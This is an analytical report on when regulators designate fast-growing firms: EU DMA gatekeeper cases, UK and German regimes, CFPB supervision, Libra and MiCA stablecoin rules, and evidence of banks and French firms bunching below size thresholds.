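The two user counts show whether a service connects customers with the businesses that want to reach them. A film-streaming service with 60 million subscribers and no outside sellers would fail the business-user test because no other business depends on it to find customers.

A firm that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). A gatekeeper's duties apply six months after designation and include letting customers move their data elsewhere and not favouring its own products. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

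The three-year condition causes a longer delay than these deadlines. A service that first met the user numbers in 2024 would complete its third year at the end of 2026 and come under the duties in about November 2027. If its users doubled every year, it would by then have more than seven times as many as at the end of 2024. Waiting three years excludes companies that are popular only briefly, but it also delays the duties for those that keep growing. The Commission can avoid this delay by designating a firm that it expects to become entrenched soon.

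### ByteDance and the limits of rebuttal

A firm that meets the numerical thresholds can try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, but its arguments must "manifestly call into question" that presumption. *Clouded Judgment*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre critical of the cloud designations, lists Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com among services that had enough users but whose owners persuaded the Commission that they weren't important gateways. The Commission also did not designate Apple's iMessage after investigating it.

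ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued that TikTok was still a challenger to bigger companies such as Meta, and that ByteDance's high market value came mainly from its business in China. The General Court (2024) dismissed the case. It accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but TikTok had since grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, even after rivals launched competing video services. A gateway must also be an important way for businesses to reach customers, but it doesn't have to be the only one.

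The judges confirmed that the Commission doesn't need to define a market or prove market power, which are the slow parts of an ordinary competition case. They also held that a company above the thresholds can't avoid the rules by pointing to another company that the Commission treated differently.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case in May 2026. ByteDance's lawyers said that a law written for entrenched companies was being applied to fast-growing ones still competing for customers. The Commission replied, according to Courthouse News, that TikTok's rapid growth was the reason to act before it was too late. The Commission has the better argument on timing, because a regulator that exempted every fast-growing company until its growth stopped would reach the most successful ones last.

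On 15 October 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that the opinion would require a company's arguments to have a "high degree of plausibility", which is more than raising doubts but less than near certainty. The opinion covers only part of ByteDance's case and does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. The litigation has not delayed the DMA's duties, which have applied to TikTok since March 2024.

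The Commission can still lose in court if it explains a designation poorly. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods. According to ICLE, the court found that the Commission's treatment of an important change in the facts was "vague and hypothetical". The ruling had little practical effect because the Commission had already withdrawn the designation after Marketplace's user numbers fell. But it matters for firms below the thresholds, where the Commission has no presumption and must rely entirely on its reasoning.

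In July 2026 the same court dismissed Apple's challenge over the App Store. It agreed with the Commission that the versions for different Apple devices are one service because they all connect app developers with users (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Applying a user threshold requires first deciding which users belong to the same service.

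### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

The DMA covers cloud computing, but no cloud company meets the user thresholds. A person who books a hotel through an app running on Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a customer of the hotel site, not of AWS. Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that cloud providers had avoided designation because they sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count.

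The DMA has a separate route for such cases. After a market investigation, the Commission can designate a firm below the thresholds if it proves from other evidence that the firm meets all three conditions. It may consider the firm's size, the advantages the firm gains from having many users or much data, and how hard it is for customers to leave. The Commission had used this route once before, in April 2024, for Apple's iPad operating system. That case was easier because the system had about 11 times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for end users.

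On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. EU financial supervisors published their list of critical suppliers on the same day, so the Commission and the supervisors were examining some of the same companies under different regimes.

In its preliminary view of 25 June 2026, the European Commission acknowledged that neither AWS nor Azure met the numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It based its view on their turnover, their lead over competitors in capacity and investment, their established customers and the cost of switching. It also found that AI tools had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure were keeping much of the extra demand from AI.

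The final decision came on 8 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* found that the two companies are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. Businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail use their clouds to run consumer services, and the providers' proprietary technology makes leaving difficult. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, until about June 2027.

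The investigation took nearly 13 months, compared with 45 working days for a firm that meets the thresholds. An extra year probably makes little difference for two services that have led their market for so long, but it would matter much more for a service growing as quickly as ChatGPT did in 2025.

Amazon intends to challenge the decision in court, according to *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026), while Microsoft objects that the Commission has ignored the growing power of Google Cloud. Before the final decision, ICLE argued in detail against designation. It argued that a gateway has to stand between businesses and their customers, and that cloud computing is only an input, like electricity or payroll software. If every input that businesses depend on were a gateway, the word would mean little more than "important".

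ICLE is right that the two kinds of dependence differ. But it accepts that lawmakers chose to include cloud computing, and it quotes the part of the DMA that refers to services able to "affect" end users, which doesn't require direct contact. Lawmakers seem to have applied a measure that works for marketplaces and social networks to cloud computing, which it doesn't suit, and the investigation was a slow way to correct that mistake.

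The evidence on whether AWS and Azure are entrenched is more mixed. ICLE notes that AWS's worldwide market share fell from about 32 percent in 2021 to 28 percent in early 2026, while Microsoft has 21 percent and Google 14 percent. Newer companies that specialise in computing for AI have gained about 5 percent. In 2024 the three largest providers also removed or sharply cut their charges for moving data elsewhere. Still, AWS's position seems fairly stable, since it lost four points in more than four years and remains the largest provider.

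ICLE also cites a survey of 753 cloud decision-makers in which 83 percent used AWS for at least some of their work and 79 percent used Azure, which means many must use both. This would be stronger evidence if companies moved the same work between providers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has cautioned that they often place different work with each, and a company that does so may find either provider hard to leave. In *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, the Open Markets Institute welcomed the preliminary decision because it thinks Amazon and Microsoft use their dominance to lock customers in.

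Microsoft's objection about Google Cloud could cause the Commission more trouble in court than ByteDance's argument did. ByteDance couldn't rely on how the Commission had treated other firms, because designation is mandatory above the thresholds. Below the thresholds, the Commission chooses which firms to investigate, so a court may expect it to justify the choice. Google Cloud is smaller, but the DMA sets no cutoff between 14 and 21 percent of the market.

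There is also some doubt about what the designation will achieve. Kirkwood identifies duties that could clearly help cloud customers, such as letting them transfer their data continuously, but thinks lawmakers wrote few of the others with cloud services in mind. A third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud, was still open in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). ICLE expects the investigation's report in about May 2027, only weeks before Amazon and Microsoft have to comply. From 12 January 2027, another EU law, the Data Act, will ban cloud providers of any size from charging customers to switch.

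None of these duties would keep a cloud service running. Kirkwood describes a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 that affected government services, healthcare, schools and policing. Easier switching might make customers less dependent on one company over several years, but it wouldn't restore a hospital's computers during an outage. To keep services running, the EU has to rely on other rules, such as its regime for critical suppliers to the financial sector.

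The Commission published its first review of the DMA in April 2026. According to ICLE, the review presented the cloud investigations as evidence that the law's "future-proofing tools" work, and it concluded that the law needed no amendment. The user and financial thresholds therefore stay as they are. Generative AI also remains off the list of covered services, so an AI developer can become a gatekeeper only through a listed service, such as a search engine. It was premature to treat the cloud investigations as evidence that the tools work, because the Commission had not yet decided either case, let alone defended a decision in court.

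### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany gave its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, a similar power in January 2021. Under section 19a of the German competition act, the authority can find that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". It considers the company's financial strength, its access to data, its activities in related markets and how much other businesses need it to reach customers. The section contains no user or turnover threshold.

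The finding covers the whole corporate group and lasts five years. The Bundeskartellamt made it for Amazon in July 2022 and for Microsoft in September 2024, without having to decide separately whether their cloud services qualified. The finding doesn't create any duties by itself, so the authority needs a further decision to prohibit a particular practice.

In the United Kingdom, the CMA can give a firm "strategic market status" for a particular digital activity. The firm must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance, for example because many other businesses rely on it. It must also have turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Unlike the DMA's thresholds, this turnover test exempts smaller companies from investigation without creating a presumption against larger ones.

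| Regime | How a firm qualifies | Time to designation | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 45 million monthly EU users | No fixed period, and ten months for ChatGPT after it published its figure | Four months after notification |
| DMA, above the thresholds | Financial and user numbers, unless the firm rebuts them | 45 working days after the firm notifies the Commission | Six months after designation |
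| DMA, below the thresholds | Evidence on all three conditions | Nearly 13 months for AWS and Azure | Six months after designation |
| German section 19a | Assessment of the whole group | About 14 months for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft | When the authority prohibits a practice |
| UK strategic market status | Assessment of one activity, with a minimum turnover | Nine months, which the CMA can extend by up to three | When the CMA imposes requirements |

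The UK also examined the cloud businesses of AWS and Microsoft. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group concluded that each had significant market power, and recommended that the CMA give priority to investigating them for strategic market status. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments on switching costs and on making services work together. The CMA can't enforce these commitments itself, but the board said it would review progress after six months. It also opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software, where it had more serious concerns.

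ICLE treats the board's choice as evidence that designation in the EU was disproportionate. But the inquiry group's findings support much of the Commission's case, since they describe two powerful companies whose customers find it hard to leave. The British and European authorities disagreed mainly about what to do next, and a clearer threshold wouldn't have settled that disagreement.

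## Acting before a firm reaches the line

After a firm crosses a threshold, the regulator still has to designate it and give it time to comply. ChatGPT's search function will therefore have spent about two years above its threshold before the extra duties apply. Some laws let regulators act earlier by designating a firm based on a forecast, supervising it because of its conduct, requiring a licence before it serves anyone, collecting reports while it is small, or responding to its rate of growth. In 2019 governments went further and stopped Facebook's digital currency before it had any users.

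### Designating on a forecast

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lets the Commission designate a firm that will foreseeably have an entrenched position "in the near future", without waiting for three years of user numbers. The Commission must first carry out a market investigation, which it aims to finish within 12 months.

Such a firm, known as an emerging gatekeeper, has lighter duties. The Commission can choose from only nine of the DMA's obligations, and may impose only those needed to stop the firm from becoming entrenched by unfair means. The nine include letting users move their data elsewhere and letting businesses charge lower prices on other sites, but not the bans on combining personal data across services and on favouring the firm's own products. This selection is sensible because customers' ability to leave matters most while a market is still open. The status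 is temporary, and the Commission is expected eventually to apply the full duties or release the firm, according to the DMA's preamble, as quoted by PYMNTS.

Early designation can bring some duties into force much sooner if the Commission starts promptly. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT "no longer looks far-fetched", since the DMA covers search engines. ChatGPT's search function first exceeded 45 million monthly EU users in 2025, so it can't meet the three-year condition before the end of 2027. The duties would begin in about November 2028. An investigation opened in January 2026 could have brought some of them into force 16 months sooner, while one opened in January 2027 would save only about four months.

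The Commission appears never to have used the lighter regime. *The rhyme and reason of gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act* (Bostoen and Monti, 2025) reviews the Commission's first 34 decisions, and only one of them, the designation of Apple's iPad operating system, came from an investigation of a service below the thresholds. The Commission relied partly on a forecast in that case, because user numbers were close to the threshold and likely to rise, according to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025). But it also found that Apple's position was already entrenched. The Commission's next investigations of this kind, opened in November 2025, concerned the cloud services AWS and Azure, which were also long established. The evidence needed for a long investigation is probably easier to find for an old service than for a young one.

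The power also covers only the types of service listed in the DMA. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Commission promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, which are on the list.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must look further ahead. *Digital Markets*, the part of a 2024 act that created strategic market status, requires it to consider at least the next five years when deciding whether a firm's market power is entrenched. The CMA doesn't have to prove that the power is certain to last that long, according to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search after considering whether AI chatbots might soon weaken Google's position.

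The five-year forward look helps with a firm that has recently become powerful, because the CMA can act without three years of past user figures. It helps much less with a firm that isn't yet powerful but is likely to become so, since the law still requires substantial market power. The turnover test (Clifford Chance, 2024) also excludes most young firms. A company whose UK turnover is £250 million and doubles every year would need two years to reach the £1 billion minimum.

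### Supervising a firm for its conduct

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can supervise a nonbank financial company of any size if it has "reasonable cause" to determine that the company's conduct poses risks to consumers. The act doesn't specify how large or how likely the risks must be, and the CFPB doesn't have to show that the company broke the law. The agency may consider assets and transactions, but there is no minimum. The CFPB's *Decision and Order* (2024) in the case of Google's subsidiary Google Payment justified this low standard by pointing to the limited consequences of supervision. A supervised company has to provide reports and accept examinations, but pays no penalty.

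The CFPB notified Google Payment on 20 March 2023 that it was considering supervision. One of its concerns was how the company investigated payments that users reported as errors. Google closed its US payment app, including payments between individuals, by early June 2024. The CFPB still designated the company on 8 November 2024, nearly 20 months after the notice, and Google Payment sued in December. On 7 May 2025, after a change of administration, the agency withdrew the order. The CFPB's *Withdrawal of Supervisory Designation* (2025) gave the product's closure as the reason and did not say the earlier findings were wrong.

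The case shows that a regulator can act late even without a size threshold. A firm that doubles every year would have more than tripled while the CFPB was deciding. Google caused some of the delay by asking the agency to pause the case and by taking longer to respond, but other companies could do the same.

It is hard to judge how well the power has worked elsewhere. According to Goodwin (2025), the CFPB has mostly used it confidentially and with the company's consent, and only a few contested designations are publicly known, including that of the lender World Acceptance in 2023. In August 2025 the CFPB proposed to narrow the power by acting only where conduct presents "a high likelihood of significant harm". This would reduce unnecessary supervision, but it would also make the power less useful for acting early, when the likelihood of harm is hardest to establish.

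In May 2025, Congress repealed a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule under which the agency would have supervised payment apps that handled at least 50 million transactions a year.

### Licences, reports and growth triggers

A licence requirement can apply to an activity from the first customer, so the regulator doesn't need to forecast a firm's growth. In the United States, a company that transfers money for the public generally needs state licences, and the EU requires authorisation for payment and electronic money businesses. Large technology companies already hold such licences through subsidiaries. But Carstens and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote these rules with small remittance firms in mind. The rules cover the owners' fitness to run the business and the protection of its customers, but not the damage a dominant platform could do.

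Regulators can also set a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for heavier duties. American investment advisers start filing confidential annual reports on their private funds at $150 million in assets, and hedge fund advisers file more detailed quarterly reports from $1.5 billion. A firm would cross that tenfold gap in about 3.3 years if it doubled every year, or about 1.7 years if it quadrupled every year. That is enough time to prepare if officials read the reports and act on them, though Silicon Valley Bank failed even with its supervisors having plenty of information.

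A growth trigger responds directly to how fast a firm grows. In a weak version, Congress requires the CFPB to monitor and report on consumer finance markets with high growth rates. American deposit insurance has a stronger version, under which an established bank with less than $10 billion in assets may have to pay a higher premium if its assets grow by more than 10 percent in a year. This rule did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank when it tripled in size, because the bank was already too large.

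Regulators should estimate how large a firm will be when new duties could bind it, using the earlier formula for delay. Growth alone is a poor trigger, since a start-up that goes from 100 customers to 1,000 has grown by 900 percent and is still harmless. Suppose a firm becomes systemic at size 100 and the duties take two years to apply. A firm of size 12 that triples every year would reach 108 by then, so the regulator should act now. If a firm of size 60 grows by 10 percent a year, it would reach only 73, so the regulator can wait.

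Fast growth rarely lasts. Yu'e Bao's growth, for example, slowed after early 2014. A rule triggered by fast growth should therefore begin by requiring reports or a closer examination, and any heavier duties should end if the firm stops growing before it becomes systemically important.

### Libra

On 18 June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that it hoped to launch in the first half of 2020. An association in Geneva, whose 28 founding members included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber, would issue it. The association would hold bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies to keep Libra's value fairly steady against all of them. Facebook would offer a digital wallet through Messenger and WhatsApp. It presented Libra as a cheap way to send money abroad and a service for the 1.7 billion adults without a bank account.

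A threshold based on Libra's size would have been useless, because the currency had no holders or reserve. But about 2.4 billion people used Facebook each month. If one in ten of them had held $100 in Libra, the reserve would have been $24 billion. A loss of confidence could then have forced the Libra Association to sell government debt and withdraw bank deposits quickly, much as a run forces a bank to sell loans. Central banks also worried that people in countries with weak currencies would switch to Libra, leaving those countries with less control over interest rates and credit.

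On the day Facebook announced Libra, Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, asked the company to stop work on it. In July Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell told Congress that Libra should not go forward until its sponsors had dealt with concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. In September French finance minister Bruno Le Maire said France could not authorise Libra's development in Europe. The Swiss regulator FINMA said the same month that Libra would need a payment system licence and have to meet extra requirements for any bank-like risks. In October a G7 working group concluded that no global stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value, should begin operating until its sponsors had addressed the risks.

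Two US senators also warned Facebook's partners Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that they could expect closer scrutiny of all their payment business if they took part. The three companies left within days, and PayPal had already gone. Later in October, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised Congress that the company would not take part in a launch anywhere without approval from US regulators.

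The association redesigned the project in April 2020 around tokens each tied to one currency, such as the dollar or the euro. In December it changed the name to Diem. In May 2021 it moved the project from Switzerland to the United States, where it planned to issue a dollar token with Silvergate, a California bank. It never received the approval it wanted, and sold its assets to Silvergate in January 2022 for about $182 million. Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead.

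Officials could act early because Facebook announced its plans a year in advance and needed their permission. In 2021, Carstens and colleagues advised central banks more generally to plan for a payment system reshaped by big technology companies, even where none is dominant yet.

The episode is less impressive as a model of how to decide. American regulators never issued a formal refusal that Facebook could challenge in court, and nobody will know whether Libra would have become systemic. Officials also concentrated on Libra, which had a famous sponsor, while the value of Tether, already the largest stablecoin, rose from less than $5 billion to more than $70 billion between Libra's announcement and the sale of Diem.

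### The EU's test for significant tokens

The EU turned much of this experience into law with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), whose stablecoin rules have applied since 30 June 2024. An issuer generally needs authorisation before it offers a stablecoin to the public. If the token is backed by several currencies, as Libra was meant to be, the European Central Bank can block authorisation if it sees a threat to monetary policy or the payment system. A company with a similar plan would therefore face a legal test before launch, and it could challenge the reasons for a refusal.

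MiCA also has stricter rules for "significant" tokens, which are those that meet at least three of seven criteria. The table applies the criteria to a hypothetical token from a messaging company, six months after its launch.

| Criterion | What it requires | The invented token |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | More than 10 million | Met, with 12 million |
| Value | More than €5 billion in tokens or reserves | Not met, at €600 million |
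| Transactions | More than 2.5 million a day, worth more than €500 million | Not met, with 1 million worth €20 million |
| Issuer | A gatekeeper under the DMA | Met |
| International activity | Significant use across borders, including for payments and remittances | Met, with heavy use for remittances |
| Links to the financial system | Significant connections | Not met |
| Other crypto business | Another such token, and at least one crypto service | Not met, with only one token |

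The token qualifies as significant even though its value is only 12 percent of the €5 billion threshold. The same token issued by a start-up with no other business would meet only two criteria and would not qualify. The gatekeeper criterion uses the issuer's existing users as a warning of how fast the token could grow, which is the information officials had about Libra. The European Banking Authority can classify the token as significant using the first report it receives after the token's authorisation.

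Under MiCA, a significant token's issuer must hold more capital, generally 3 percent of the reserve instead of 2 percent, and carry out liquidity stress tests. Issuers of tokens backed by several currencies must report quarterly once the token's value exceeds €100 million. If people use such a token for more than 1 million payments a day, worth more than €200 million, in one currency area, the issuer must stop creating new tokens. A token that quadruples in value every year would take about 2.8 years to grow from €100 million to €5 billion, so supervisors should have time to prepare.

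However, the test might not have covered Libra as Facebook designed it. The criterion is whether the issuer is a gatekeeper, and Libra's issuer would have been an association in which Facebook was one of 28 members. The DMA treats companies under common control as one firm, but Facebook could have argued that it didn't control the association. If that argument had succeeded, Libra would have needed to meet three of the other criteria. A better criterion would have been whether a gatekeeper distributes the token, since Facebook's user base was the reason for concern.

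### Rules for the activity or the whole group

In response to Libra, FINMA appealed to the principle of "same risks, same rules", which would treat Facebook like any other company offering the same service. The G7, however, was concerned that Facebook's existing network could make Libra global very quickly. An identical token from a small company would have caused much less alarm.

Supporters of activity-based regulation usually call their principle "same activity, same regulation". It prevents a technology company from gaining an advantage over a bank just by holding a different kind of licence, and it doesn't penalise a company for succeeding in another business. FSOC's proposal to examine activities before individual firms is based on similar reasoning.

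Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) think activity-based rules are not enough for big technology companies. Ehrentraud, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Big tech regulation*, point out that many of these groups already comply with such rules through their licensed subsidiaries. The remaining risks come largely from combining different businesses in one group. A payment subsidiary may depend on the same data and computers as an online shop, and a group can use its customers in one market to dominate another. Shin (2021), in *Issues in the regulation of big techs in finance*, gives this as the reason for adding rules for the whole company, which can take better account of how problems spread between its businesses.

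Suppose two companies each process €10 million of payments a day. One does nothing else, while the other also runs an online marketplace and a messaging app with 100 million users, and uses the same login system for all three services. The same payment rules would apply to both companies. But if the second company's login system failed, payments, trade and communication could all stop together. That company could also offer its payment service to 100 million people overnight.

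Ehrentraud and colleagues consider two ways to regulate a group that combines financial and other businesses. Under "segregation", the group would have to separate its financial business and limit what it shares with the rest, such as data and technology. Under "inclusion", the whole group would have to meet requirements on governance, conduct and its ability to keep services running, with capital requirements only where appropriate. Segregation is simpler, but it could remove some of the benefits of combining the businesses, such as loans to merchants whose sales records show that they can repay. Inclusion would keep more of them, but supervisors would need to understand a much larger company.

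The BIS researchers have the stronger argument about large groups, but they offer little evidence yet on how well either approach works. Activity-based rules remain the better starting point for acting early, because regulators don't have to predict which firms will succeed. Regulators should add rules for a large group when it has enough users for its financial business to grow quickly to a large size, even if that business is still small.

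### Deciding under uncertainty

A regulator has to decide how likely a danger must be before it acts, whatever tool it uses. Let p be the chance that the firm becomes systemic before the next review, H the net gain from early action if it does, and C the net loss from early action if it doesn't. The expected gain is pH, and the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Acting early is worthwhile when the expected gain is larger, which is true when p exceeds C/(C + H).

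If C is 1 and H is 20, the regulator should act when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If it acts early on 100 firms that each have a 5 percent chance of becoming systemic, then on average it imposes a cost of 1 on 95 firms that never become systemic and gains 20 from each of the other five. The total gain is 100 and the total cost is 95. Early supervision can therefore be justified even when most of the supervised firms never become systemic.

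If reviews take place once a year and new duties take another year to apply, p should cover the next two years. Early action would gain much less if the next review came soon enough for the regulator to wait safely.

The regulator should also compare the available tools with each other. The figures below are invented.

| Action | C | H | Better than the next lighter option when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
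| Require reports | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Supervise the firm | 1 | 20 | 6% |
| Block the launch | 10 | 25 | 64% |

Blocking the launch is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 29 percent. But when p is 40 percent, blocking has an expected net gain of 4, compared with 7.4 for supervision. Supervision remains better until p reaches 64 percent, because it prevents most of the harm at a tenth of the cost. This supports increasing a firm's duties gradually as it grows.

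In 2019 no authority had a system ready for supervising a private world currency, so governments may have had good reason to doubt that supervision of Libra would work. If supervision had gained only 5 instead of 20, blocking would have been the best choice once p exceeded about a third. A regulator that prepares workable supervision in advance will need to block products less often.

The values of p and H are guesses. With C at 1, the minimum p that justifies acting is about 17 percent if H is 5, but only 1 percent if H is 100. A regulator who puts p at 30 percent should act in either case, while one who puts it at 5 percent can't decide without a better estimate of H. Refusing to act also relies on a guess that p or H is low. A sensible regulator would state these assumptions and begin by requiring reports, which impose little burden and provide better figures for the next decision.

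Discretion can also lead to favouritism. In its complaint against the CFPB, Google Payment Corporation (2024) argued that the agency's interpretation would let it supervise any covered company that had ever done something the agency considered risky. Officials could use such a power against companies they dislike, or spare those with political friends. Published criteria, written reasons and court review reduce this danger. MiCA has an advantage here because anyone can check four of its seven criteria against fairly clear facts, though the official reports may be confidential.

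In September 2025 the CFPB stopped publishing its final designation decisions, according to CU Times' *CFPB Reverses Course on Supervisory Disclosure Rule* (2025). The agency argued that companies might accept supervision only because they feared that contesting it would damage their reputation. But if all decisions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether similar companies are treated alike. A regulator could publish its reasoning without the company's name, or wait to publish until any appeal is over.

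Early duties may also stop the companies most likely to challenge an established firm. Bostoen and Monti warn that a designated challenger has to bear compliance costs and accept limits on how it uses data that the larger firm didn't face while it was growing. Microsoft similarly argued that if its search engine, Bing, became a gatekeeper, Microsoft would have to offer users of its browser a choice of search engines, and most would probably choose Google.

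The cost C should therefore include what customers lose if a useful competitor never grows, such as the cheap money transfers that Facebook promised. The DMA's lighter regime partly answers this objection, because its duties mainly help customers to leave. But a regulator must also be able to release a firm promptly when a forecast proves wrong. According to the European Commission, Meta asked it on 5 March 2024 to remove Facebook Marketplace from the gatekeeper rules and waited more than 13 months for the decision. Such a wait would be much harder for a small company, so early duties should end automatically after a year or two unless the regulator renews them with fresh evidence.

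## How firms adjust to thresholds

A firm that expects to reach a threshold can change its plans before the regulator acts. It may stop growing just below the threshold to avoid the extra duties. If it believes that governments rescue firms above a certain size, it may pay to reach that size sooner. Economists have found both kinds of behaviour among American banks, though at different sizes and in different decades.

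### Counting the firms below the line

Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms just below a threshold. To measure it, researchers first estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so researchers can fit a curve to firms well away from the threshold and extend it across the threshold. They then compare this estimate with the actual count. If new duties began at $10 billion in assets, for example, bunching would appear as more firms just below $10 billion than estimated.

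| Assets | Banks predicted | Banks counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8–9 billion | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| $9–10 billion | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| $10–11 billion | 42 | 24 | −18 |
| $11–12 billion | 36 | 34 | −2 |
| $12–13 billion | 31 | 31 | 0 |

The 20 extra banks below the threshold match the 20 missing above it, so 20 banks are probably deliberately staying below it. But the curve could be wrong, or bankers might like round numbers. Careful researchers therefore also check the years before the rule and round numbers that have no legal meaning.

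The Dodd-Frank Act created a threshold of this kind at $10 billion in assets. Banks above it faced examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, annual stress tests and a cap that roughly halved their debit card fees. *Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), by two New York Fed researchers, looked at banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion. In the five years or so before the act, 48 percent of the quarterly figures in that range were below $10 billion, compared with 77 percent afterwards. It found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

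Before the act, about 15 percent of banks just short of the $10 billion threshold went on to spend the next four quarters above it, compared with 7 percent afterwards. The comparison rests on only 41 crossings in total, and some banks that stayed below may only have been waiting for a suitable merger.

### What bunching reveals about cost

*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimates the cost of regulation from banks' behaviour, whereas regulators usually ask the regulated firms, which want to be rid of the rules. Suppose extra duties apply to banks with at least $10 billion in assets. A bank that would otherwise have $10.1 billion can avoid them by giving up its least profitable 1 percent of business, which costs it almost nothing. A bank that would otherwise have $20 billion would lose far more by shrinking than by complying. For a bank of some size between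 these two, shrinking and complying cost the same, and the paper infers the cost of the duties from that size.

Let m be that bank's natural size divided by the threshold. In the model, where a bank has to pay more for deposits as it grows, the duties cost a share of profits equal to

1 − (1 + ln m) / m

Using data from 2010 to 2018, Alvero and colleagues estimated that the duties that begin at $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41 percent of its annual profits, and that those that begin at $50 billion cost a further 0.11 percent. Only banks that would otherwise have grown to between $10 billion and about $11 billion, or between $50 billion and about $52 billion, had a reason to stay below the threshold. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs together come to about $4.2 million a year, enough to employ 52 compliance officers. The researchers found no cost at $20 billion or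 $40 billion, where no new duties begin.

These estimates are far below what banks report. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate, but the estimates may also be too low. Liberty Street Economics cites an estimate by Fed economists that the cap on debit card fees alone cost banks with more than $10 billion in assets about $10 billion a year. If that loss were only 0.41 percent of profits, and profits were 1.6 percent of assets, these banks would need about $150 trillion in assets, several times the size of the whole American banking system. Estimates based on bunching probably understate the cost because a bank that expects to pass the threshold within a year or two anyway saves little by waiting.

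In a simulation with the model, banks with more than $50 billion in assets gained market share after Dodd-Frank, although they faced the strictest rules. The law's supporters would not have wanted this result. Medium-sized banks limited their growth to avoid the thresholds, and fewer small banks entered the market.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) estimated what this threshold costs the economy, using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. It found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a dip in the number above it. Based on this pattern, it estimated that the cost of the laws was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

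If a firm with 49 employees hired one more and the tax applied to all 50, the tax would add 1.15 salaries to the firm's costs, so the fiftieth employee would cost more than twice as much as the forty-ninth. Some productive firms therefore stay at 49, and those that grow past 50 hire fewer people than they otherwise would.

In their main case, Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss at 3.4 percent of GDP. Workers bear most of it and large firms a smaller share, while small firms gain. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent, because firms would pass on some of the cost through lower pay instead of employing fewer people. A 2013 version of the study, using data from 2002 to 2007, put the loss below 1 percent with flexible wages and above 5 percent with rigid ones. The result evidently depends at least as much on how wages adjust as on the threshold itself.

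The 3.4 percent figure doesn't apply to thresholds based on assets or users, because these don't directly tax hiring. It also excludes any benefits of the laws. But the study shows that the cost of a threshold includes the lost output of firms that stay small, which would not appear in a survey of compliance costs.

### Jumping past the threshold

Most banks that come close to $10 billion in assets don't stay just below it. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, counted 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, of which only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. After Dodd-Frank, banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then sped up as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

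In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Nicoletti explained that a merger spreads the fixed costs of the new duties over more assets. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of assets for a bank with $10 billion but 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion. Banks just above the threshold are worst off, and a merger lets a bank move well past that size in one step.

Marsh and Jacobs, in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, found that 61 banks crossed $10 billion in assets between mid-2010 and the end of 2024. Four went on to pass $50 billion, with median growth of 17 percent a year, or about 7 percent without mergers. The other 57 grew by nearly 10 percent a year, or 4.6 percent without mergers. Mergers made little difference to growth among banks that stayed below the threshold. Banks that buy others may well already be better managed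 or more ambitious, so these figures can't show how many mergers the threshold caused.

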